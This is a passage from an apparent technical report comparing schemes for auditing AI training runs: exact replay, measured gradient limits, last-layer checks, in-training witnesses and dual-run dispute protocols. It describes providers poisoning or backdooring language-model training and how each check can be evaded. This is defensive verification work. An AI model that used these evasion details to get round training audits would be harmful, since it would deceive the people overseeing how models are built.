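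Gensyn reported a much smaller slowdown in 2025 for an earlier version of the same software. It found that exact arithmetic slowed the training of a Llama model with one billion weights by 67% on an A100 GPU, compared with 32-bit training on a single GPU. Most developers now train at lower precision, where ordinary software is much faster, so the factor of five is more realistic.

One H100 would need about 880 days to replay all of OPEN-1B, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. The volunteers would need to coordinate, because if they picked steps at random, 80,957 replays (as many as there are steps) would leave about 37% of the steps unchecked, and covering every step would take about 12 times that many. A volunteer could also report a match without doing the work. A false report of a mismatch is easier to expose, because anyone can repeat the step.

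In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues found another way to replay training exactly. The trainer computes in 64 bits and rounds to 32 after each operation, which usually removes the differences between GPUs. Rounding fails to do this when a result lies close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such results, and the verifier copies the choice. The trainer must record only these choices, because copying others can create new errors. If the trainer rounded 1.9999 up to 2, a verifier who got 2.0001 and also rounded up would get 3.

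Srivastava and colleagues used these records to reproduce training exactly on all three GPU types, for models with up to 117 million weights. According to Gensyn, the method makes training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and produces 18 MB of rounding records per step for GPT-2. Gensyn also objects that the differences are not guaranteed to stay small enough for the rounding to remove. The method needs higher precision than the model itself uses, but developers have been moving to lower precision to save time.

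### Measuring how much honest replays differ

In OVIG, Su and colleagues accept small differences, within limits they set by measuring honest training. Before the provider starts, somebody trains honestly for a short stretch and replays it on different GPU models, of which Su and colleagues used ten. After each replay, the program computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the replayed weights and one at the saved weights. For each entry of the gradient, it notes the largest difference on any GPU. It then records the 1st to 100th percentiles of these differences, in both absolute and relative terms. The limits for the audit are three times these percentiles.

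During the audit, the verifier replays an interval, computes the same two gradients, and rejects the interval if any percentile exceeds its limit. Su and colleagues compare gradients because clipping and scaling can make a deviation hard to see in the weights. They use percentiles because a single overall distance can hide a large change in a few entries.

The limits rejected every interval in which the provider took shortcuts or altered the data. Su and colleagues also tested a provider that knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as it could without exceeding them. With no check, this attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. It changed none under OVIG's limits, even with intervals of 2,000 steps. With intervals of that length, a check based on the overall distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning,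 let the attack succeed every time.

Honest providers face some risk of rejection. Without the factor of three, the limits rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. With it, they rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals when Su and colleagues reused limits from one dataset on another, and at most 0.1% when they changed the layers trained or the length of the input. If errors are treated as independent across intervals, an audit that opens 25 intervals would reject 2.5% of honest runs at the 0.1% rate and 24% at the 1.1% rate, so setting new limits for each dataset is worth the effort.

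The low overhead estimate is for a favourable case, in which the provider trained only 25 million of the model's weights with an optimizer that keeps no running averages. Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage for a million-step run from 91 TiB to 46 GiB. A provider training a whole large model with AdamW would need far more storage. OVIG also doesn't cover attacks aimed directly at the optimizer's running averages.

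### Re-running only the last layers

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed to check a single step. The verifier starts from the same weights and batch as the trainer but updates only the last layer or last few layers, then measures how far those layers are from the trainer's version. It still needs the full forward pass but can stop the backward pass early. The check was sometimes three times faster than the training step, roughly as expected if the forward pass is a third of the work.

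The check was tested on fine-tuning runs with a backdoor in part of the batch. For three of the four models, checking the output layer alone was enough to detect the attack when 10% of the examples were poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, this worked only at 50%, though checking a few earlier layers as well helped. The check became less accurate when the trainer took several steps between audits, because the verifier's early layers stayed frozen while the trainer's changed. It also requires the trainer and verifier to use identical hardware, and the models tested had at most about 1.5 billion weights.

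A change confined to the early layers would pass, because the verifier never compares them. Clipping also scales the last layers' gradient according to the norm of the whole gradient, which this verifier hasn't computed. It would have to use the norm from the log, so it couldn't confirm that value.

### Checking steps while training runs

Training Witnesses, the system by Liu and Sharma, replays steps during training instead of afterwards. A recording program on the trainer's computer commits to the state before and after each update. It draws a random number only after committing, and uses it to decide whether to repeat the update. About 1% of updates are repeated. The data needed for the replay are still in the computer's memory, so the trainer doesn't have to keep a checkpoint for every step that might be checked.

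Hashing all the weights at each step would be slow, so the program first compresses them. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, then hashes the product, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. A change to the weights can leave the sketch the same only if it affects many weights. For example, if a row of 2,048 weights has a sketch of 21 numbers, a change must affect at least 22 weights in that row to leave the sketch the same.

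The mathematical guarantee is weak for small, targeted changes. When the program repeats an update, it compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. If an attacker alters 22 of two billion weights without changing the sketch or the optimizer state, the proof guarantees only about a one in ten billion chance of detection. Liu and Sharma tried to optimise a model against the sketch and detected every attempt they report, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a better attack.

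If the program checks each update with 1% probability, it has only a 1% chance of re-running a particular altered step. Liu and Sharma found that detection was nearly certain at realistic amounts of poisoned data, but they spread the poisoned data evenly over the run.

The practical version depends on the trainer being unable to forge or modify the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and check that nobody has altered the surrounding software, but describe part of this protection as best-effort. This protection may be enough for a public leaderboard, its intended use, but an inspector dealing with a state would want something stronger.

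### Comparing two complete runs

A client can avoid sampling by paying two trainers to do the same run. Gensyn's Verde protocol guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest and the arithmetic is exact. If the results differ, each trainer sends the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. A referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes disagree, and the trainers re-run the interval before it with 20 closer checkpoints. They repeat this until they reach a single step. These re-runs add 1/20 + 1/400 + …, or about 5%, to each trainer's computation. The referee then recomputes only the first disputed operation in that step.

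If the log has a hash for every step, the referee can skip the first part of this search and compare the two logs line by line. For OPEN-1B, each list of state hashes would take up less than 3 MB.

Verde would find a single altered step with certainty, but it requires a second trainer to repeat the full run. If both trainers are dishonest and report the same wrong result, the client receives it without any dispute. This could happen if both use a data centre controlled by one attacker.

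The published costs of these designs are hard to compare, because they fall on different people and come from models of very different sizes:

| Design | Condition for accepting a step | Reported cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Every bit matches | Training about 5 times slower | 1.61 billion weights, trained from scratch |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Every bit matches, using rounding records | Training 1.2 to 1.4 times as long | Up to 117 million weights |
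| Su and colleagues | Gradient differences stay within measured limits | 14.3% more computation with 5% of intervals checked | Part of a 4-billion-weight model, and three smaller models |
| Liu and Sharma | Sketch, optimizer state and one weight match | Up to 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory | Up to 2.02 billion weights |
| Seddik and colleagues | Last layers nearly match | As little as a third of a step for each check | Fine-tuning, up to about 1.5 billion weights |
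| Gensyn | Both trainers' hashes match | At least one extra full run | Exact arithmetic on models up to 8 billion weights |

Exact replay gives the clearest answers, provided the prover accepts slower training. A client who has hired a cloud provider to fine-tune a model will probably find measured limits more practical. Neither method is likely to catch a single altered step unless the verifier repeats a large part of the run.

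### What a match or a mismatch shows

The conclusion depends on which comparison failed:

| Result | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|
| The opened state or batch doesn't match its hash | The prover handed over something other than what it committed to. Rounding can't explain this. |
| The new state matches, but the loss or gradient norm doesn't | The update was correct, but the log entry is wrong or uses a different definition. |
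| Everything matches exactly | The declared batch leads from the old state to the new one. |
| Everything matches within a tolerance | The same, except for changes too small for the tolerance to exclude. |
| The new state doesn't match | The prover and verifier did different computations. |
| The prover can't or won't open the step | The step is unverified, and the prover has failed the check if the rules required it to keep the data. |

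Srivastava and colleagues treat a refusal to answer within the time limit as a failed audit. This is harsh on a prover that has lost a checkpoint by accident, but without the rule any dishonest prover could avoid the audit by claiming to have lost one.

A new state that doesn't match is the hardest result to interpret, because it has several possible causes. The prover may have tampered with the step, used undeclared data, or run a slightly different version of the software. A chip on either side may have made an error. If the limits were set by measurement, an honest step may also have fallen outside them by chance.

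Repeating the step on a third machine helps show whose computation was wrong. Su and colleagues have every member of a committee replay each chosen interval, and the majority decides. Srivastava and colleagues' scheme lets a judge penalise either the trainer for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm. But even if every other machine disagrees with the prover, the cause could be either a faulty chip or a deliberate change.

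The verifier can narrow down the cause of a mismatch by recovering the clipped gradient from the two opened states, using the AdamW formula, and subtracting the clipped gradient it computed from the declared batch. In OPEN-1B's main phase, each of the 48 GPUs processed six small groups of sequences per step. If leaving out one GPU's six groups accounts for the difference, that GPU probably failed to contribute. If no combination of the declared data accounts for it, undeclared data become more likely. Neither result is conclusive, since an insider could also tamper with a single GPU's work.

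Before accusing the prover, a verifier that finds a mismatch should therefore replay the neighbouring steps, other steps that used the same machine, and the steps just after any change of software. Whatever its cause, the error affects every later state, even if the program computed the later steps correctly. If step 60,000 of OPEN-1B's run was wrong, the prover could return to the last state that the verifier accepts and repeat about a quarter of the run's steps, keeping the abandoned records in the log.
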